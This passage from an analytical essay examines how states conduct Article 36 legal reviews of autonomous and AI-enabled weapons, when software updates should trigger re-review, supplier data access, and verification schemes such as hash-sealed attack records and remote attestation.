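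The reviewers then look for a treaty that specifically bans or restricts that kind of weapon, such as the treaty on blinding lasers. If there is none, they apply general rules such as the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, not by every possible misuse.

Legal reviewers' evidence includes test results, computer models, technical specifications and information about how engineers trained the software. Buchan warns that if a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians well in tests but nobody can explain why, its success may be "more luck than judgement". This is less of a worry when the weapon is used in conditions like those of the tests than when reviewers have to decide how far the results apply to other conditions. Buchan would require the technical experts to prove their case. If they cannot, reviewers may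 have to reject the weapon or restrict it to defence, stable surroundings or direct human control.

Reviewers can also attach conditions when they approve a weapon that is lawful in some places but not in others. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. Reviewers could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to the conditions in which it is accurate.

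Such conditions work only if an officer can apply them, and "use only where civilians are few" is too vague. Suppose reviewers want at least 95% of a munition's matches to be armoured vehicles. If its classifier accepts 95% of armoured vehicles and 2% of civilian ones, the number of civilian vehicles *c* and armoured vehicles *a* in the area must satisfy

0.02*c* / (0.02*c* + 0.95*a*) ≤ 0.05,

which simplifies to *c* ≤ 2.5*a*. The condition would then allow at most five civilian vehicles for every two armoured ones. An officer could compare that ratio with a drone survey, though only roughly, because the enemy hides its armour.

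The officer also has to know that the condition exists. Buchan quotes a report of a 2023 expert meeting where several participants wanted users and their legal advisers to understand the conditions for which reviewers had examined a weapon. States tend to keep their reviews secret, so a restriction written in a ministry could easily fail to reach the unit that launches the weapon. The restriction would be harder to overlook if the mission-planning software could reject orders outside the approved conditions.

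### The few states known to conduct reviews

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Those countries presumably include the United States and Israel, which are not parties. If so, at most 17 parties, or about one in ten, are known to conduct reviews.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned in 2017 that Article 36 could be less able to control future military technology because so few states were known to have review procedures. Its compendium from that year describes the procedures of seven European states, New Zealand and the United States. The compendium relies on the governments' own answers to a questionnaire, so it is better evidence of what their procedures are than of how rigorously they follow them. Some other states may conduct reviews in secret. According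 to the ICRC, parties can ask one another about their internal procedures, but the answers would not show whether a particular munition had passed review.

The United Kingdom reviews equipment even when another country's forces already use it, and reviews a weapon again after any change in its use or capability. Like some other states, it also considers how the law may develop, presumably to avoid buying weapons that a treaty might soon ban. The talks in Geneva are due to continue for two years, so British reviewers have a practical reason to ask whether a munition can change its own mission limits, even though no treaty yet forbids this.

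JSP 936, the British defence ministry's directive on dependable AI, is broader than a legal review. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that it requires "ambitious, safe and responsible practices" in all defence projects that include AI. In response, each command has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. But the ministry's new procurement model, adopted in 2024, contains no explicit guidance on how purchases should reflect these commitments. Under this model, the ministry aims to deliver a minimum usable version quickly and improve it in service. A munition bought this way would enter service with software that the ministry already planned to replace, so a single review at that point would soon be out of date.

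Australia's approach suits such a weapon better. Its 2024 guide extends the review of an autonomous weapon from inception through acquisition and into service. Reviewers can find a weapon "generally lawful" and attach considerations for its use. Australia has also convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons. At the latest, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts described national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). These meetings can spread good methods, but they don't let one state check another's conclusions.

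### When an updated weapon counts as new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not define the word. Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes new when it undergoes a material change, and that reviewers therefore do not have to examine an AI weapon continuously. In his example, software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into their own networks. A drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel does not need one, because its function stays the same.

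The change to a lighter drone is easy to misjudge, because whether it is material depends on how commanders use it. Suppose the army uses the saved fuel to extend each search from 60 to 90 minutes. If the drone encounters 20 civilian vehicles an hour and has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one wrong flag per search rises from 33% to 45%.

Any rule on re-review would be harder to apply to a reusable armed drone whose software changes every week. The table compares three possible triggers for a new review.

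| What happens | Review after any software change | Review after a change in use or capability | Review when error rates leave the approved range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix the battery software | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers add radar vans to the target types | Yes | Yes | Yes, since no range exists for radar vans |
| Engineers retrain the classifier on new camouflage | Yes | Arguable | Depends on the tests |
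| The army moves the drone from desert to farmland | No | Yes, if "use" includes the place | Yes, if errors increase there |

A full review after every software change would be too slow. If the software changed weekly and each review took eight weeks, reviewers would always be approving software that was eight versions old. The delay could also endanger civilians. Goussac and Boulanin note that in Ukraine, adversaries can develop countermeasures that cancel an AI system's advantage within months. If the enemy hides its tanks and the drone keeps its old classifier, a larger share of the vehicles it identifies as targets will be civilian.

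Reviewing only changes in use or capability would avoid most of that work, but it could miss a material change in the retrained classifier. The target type is still "armoured vehicles", so an engineer could honestly report that the drone does the same job as before. Yet extra training can improve a classifier's average accuracy while making it worse on particular vehicles, as Shaya found with radar images. Testing the new version is the only way to know whether retraining caused a material change, so the tests have to come before the decision on whether a legal review is needed.

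A practical rule would require automatic tests of every software update, and a legal review only when the results fall outside limits approved by lawyers. The limits should apply separately to each kind of terrain, because a good average can hide a bad result in wet fields. The tests also have to be large enough to detect a small rise in errors. If the approved rate of wrong matches is 2% and the limit is 2.5%, testing on images of 1,000 civilian vehicles gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference testers are looking for. With 10,000 vehicles, the standard error is 0.14 points. A computer could replay that many stored images overnight, but testers would need to keep adding recent images from the war.

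Each version also has to be compared with the last one the lawyers approved, rather than with the previous week's. If each weekly update multiplies the rate of wrong matches by 1.02, no single change looks important, but the rate rises from 2% to 5.6% in a year. In an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones, this raises the chance that the drone's first attack hits a civilian vehicle from 30% to 54%. If the rate had a fixed limit of 2.5%, the drone would need a new review at the twelfth update.

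Tests will miss some faults, so mistakes in service should also trigger a review. Deveraux proposes standard procedures for reporting and investigating unintended engagements, and suggests a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. These measures would help most where the army controls the ground after an attack and can examine what the drone hit. Buchan adds that a state must review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon has not.

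None of these triggers works well for a drone that learns during its missions, because testers cannot examine the next version before the drone uses it. Reviewers could approve such a drone for places where even its worst plausible errors would be lawful, such as a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships. Elsewhere, they could require that the drone save what it learns but not use it until testers approve the new version.

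### What suppliers know and armies do not

A state can review an update only if the supplier provides the update and enough information about it. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states cannot simply accept suppliers' assurances and need to be able to test the claims independently, with their own experts or trusted outside evaluators. According to Buchan, the law similarly requires a state that buys a weapon to conduct its own review, and the state may not rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government.

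Source code is of limited use to reviewers. They can confirm from a simple timer's code that a munition stops searching after 60 minutes, but a classifier's code mostly describes how to run the network. The classifier's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Training data are more useful. If nearly all the pictures of tractors came from dry farmland, reviewers know that the munition needs tests in wet fields. Test results are the most directly useful, provided the supplier hands over the result for every vehicle and includes the trials that went badly.

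Suppliers have commercial reasons to withhold all of this, so states have to secure access before they sign the contract. Goussac and Boulanin call contracting a critical opportunity because the contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular failures. It can also require the supplier to share the documents that lawyers need and to accept repeated assessments as the software changes. A 2022 Pentagon plan called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies when a product cannot be used in line with the department's ethical principles.

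For the drone with weekly updates, the army would also need the right to refuse an update and keep flying the approved version. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier updates the software continuously, usually through the cloud. Without the right to refuse updates, an army that bought a weapon this way might have to choose between untested software and a drone that no longer worked. It would also need to keep testing after the supplier's contract ended.

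Some armies are trying to buy equipment much faster. In Ukraine, military units can buy more than 1,000 products directly from an online marketplace run by Brave1, a state defence technology programme. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but Goussac and Boulanin found little public detail about it. A central review is efficient because brigades do not need their own specialists in weapons law. But if a manufacturer later sends new software straight to a brigade, somebody has to make sure the reviewers see it.

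In November 2025 the British defence ministry launched a trial platform called the AI Model Arena to compare AI models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Such a platform could give reviewers evidence that does not come from the seller. It would stay useful only if the ministry hid some of the test images from suppliers, who could otherwise train their software to do well on those images.

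Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. This seems right, because a manufacturer that learns the required error rate only after building its classifier may have to start again. An enemy would also learn much less from a published limit, such as one wrong match per 400 civilian vehicles, than from a table of the conditions in which a weapon fails.

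A small country that buys a few hundred drones may have neither the money for such tests nor the bargaining power to demand the data. SIPRI (2015) noted that testing autonomous weapons requires significant technical and financial resources, and saw this as a strong reason for states to share information. Buyers of the same drone could divide the work, with one testing it in snow and another in farmland. Each would still have to reach its own legal conclusion and trust the others not to reveal the drone's weaknesses.

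### Why inspecting a weapon proves little

A rival government has no contract with the manufacturer, so to find out whether another state's munitions stay within their assigned areas, it needs that state's cooperation or some way to check from outside.

States follow some rules on weapons without any system of checks. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) gives the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers as examples. Doctors can recognise the injuries those weapons cause, but a munition that enlarged its search area without its operators knowing would leave the same crater as one that stayed within its limits.

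Gubrud and Altmann wrote their paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that seeks limits on military robots. They wanted a treaty that banned autonomous weapons but still allowed remotely controlled ones. Such a treaty is difficult to verify because an army might make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous by changing a software setting or installing a new program. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contained no autonomous option, and expected states to find any such inspection far too intrusive.

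A limit on the area where a munition can operate is also hard to verify. Inspectors might confirm that the munition cannot leave a 10 km square, but technicians could load different software the next day. The inspection itself could require reading the program and its target library. If the weapon homes on radar, a rival who saw the library would learn which of its own radar signals the weapon recognises and how to change them to avoid recognition.

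In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose regular inspections of the places where states develop, test, make, store and use autonomous weapons, supported by national intelligence. They place some hope in the fact that effective autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. These measures would detect a large new programme more easily than a software change. Many drones already steer themselves at the end of an attack, so a trial of autonomous target selection might look like an ordinary flight in satellite images.

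### Sealed records of attacks

Because inspectors could not prove that a weapon lacked an autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to prove afterwards that a person had ordered a particular attack. Their scheme uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a large, unknown file from its hash.

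In one proposed scheme, an operator needs a personal physical key to use the weapon. The control station records what the operator sees, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. When the operator orders an attack, the last part of this recording becomes the official record. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the record's hash with the time of the command. The state keeps the record itself.

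The control station's glass box then sends the hash and the time to a glass box on the weapon, which detects when the weapon fires and records that time too. If a person at that station ordered the attack, the command must come before the shot. An international organisation would inspect the boxes regularly and collect the hashes. After a suspicious attack, it could ask the state for the original record, recalculate the hash and compare it with the one it had collected. If the state had edited the video, the hashes would not match.

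Hashes protect secrets well, but not perfectly. Gubrud and Altmann think that a thief who stole the database would learn nothing useful from the hashes, which they call "strings of gibberish". But the times alone would show how many attacks an army had made and when. An enemy might then work out that a unit was running short of munitions. Delaying the collection of the hashes would reduce this risk.

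The scheme would need changes to check the limits on an autonomous weapon, because nobody orders the individual attack. For a loitering munition, the control station could seal the mission parameters at launch. When the munition began its dive, it could seal a log of its position, the time, the camera image and the classifier's score. Investigators who obtained both records could check whether the attack happened within the permitted area and time, and see what the classifier had mistaken for a target.

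Mission parameters are much easier to guess than a video. With 20 target types, 60 time limits and a million map squares, there are only 1.2 billion possible orders. A computer could hash them all within minutes and find the one that matched. The control station can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to each order before hashing it.

A harder problem is that a loitering munition usually destroys its own glass box. It would have to transmit its log, or at least the log's hash, before impact, when jamming is most likely to block the signal. If only the hash arrived, investigators would have no log to check against it. A state could also block the transmission itself and blame enemy jamming. A reusable drone avoids most of these problems if it returns.

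A sealed record also proves only that nobody has changed it since the device sealed it. If an enemy has fed the munition a false position, the log will contain that false position. An army that wanted to hide an attack could also use a weapon it had never registered. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, which would be a huge task for an army that buys cheap drones by the thousand.

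Even so, sealed records would be much better than what investigators have now. The UN panel on Libya could not establish whether any Kargu-2 drone had attacked without an operator's command. A record from the control station could have shown this, if the forces that used the drone had kept it and agreed to release it.

### Proving which software a weapon runs

Remote attestation, a technique from computer security, checks which software a machine is running without revealing the software. A protected chip in the munition calculates a hash of the program as it loads. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash together with a private key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops the state from replaying an old answer. If the hash matches one that the state registered earlier, the munition has loaded the registered version.

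Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every munition. If a state had loaded different software on 1% of a large stock, inspectors who used attestation to check 299 munitions chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been altered. But they can choose only from the munitions that the state shows them, and the state could change the software on the rest after they left.

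Attestation identifies the software without showing what it does. Someone still has to examine the registered version, and few states would let a rival read their target-recognition software. A separate monitor of the kind used in run-time assurance would make this easier. The monitor, which enforces the area, the time limit and the number of attacks, can be small and contain no secret target data. A state could publish the monitor, let others verify it and use attestation to show that its munitions carry it, while keeping the target-recognition software secret.

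The inspectors would also need to trust the chip and the wiring. A state that made its own chips could build one that always gave the approved answer, or run a hidden wire around the monitor to the warhead. Inspectors could take apart randomly chosen munitions to make cheating riskier, but the owner might fear revealing too much about the rest of the design.

A sealed record can show that one munition attacked inside its area at minute 34, but not that it was incapable of leaving the area. Attestation of a published monitor gives more evidence of what the munition can do, but none of where it went on a particular day. The record matters more to a farmer's family who want to know why he died. A neighbouring government that fears a swarm crossing its border needs evidence about the weapons before anyone launches them, so even a perfect record of the attack would come too late.

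The two methods would work better together if the munition recorded a hash of its software at launch. Investigators could then tell whether the lawyers had reviewed the version that killed the farmer. They would still need test results, which the state may not share, to learn how often that version mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles.
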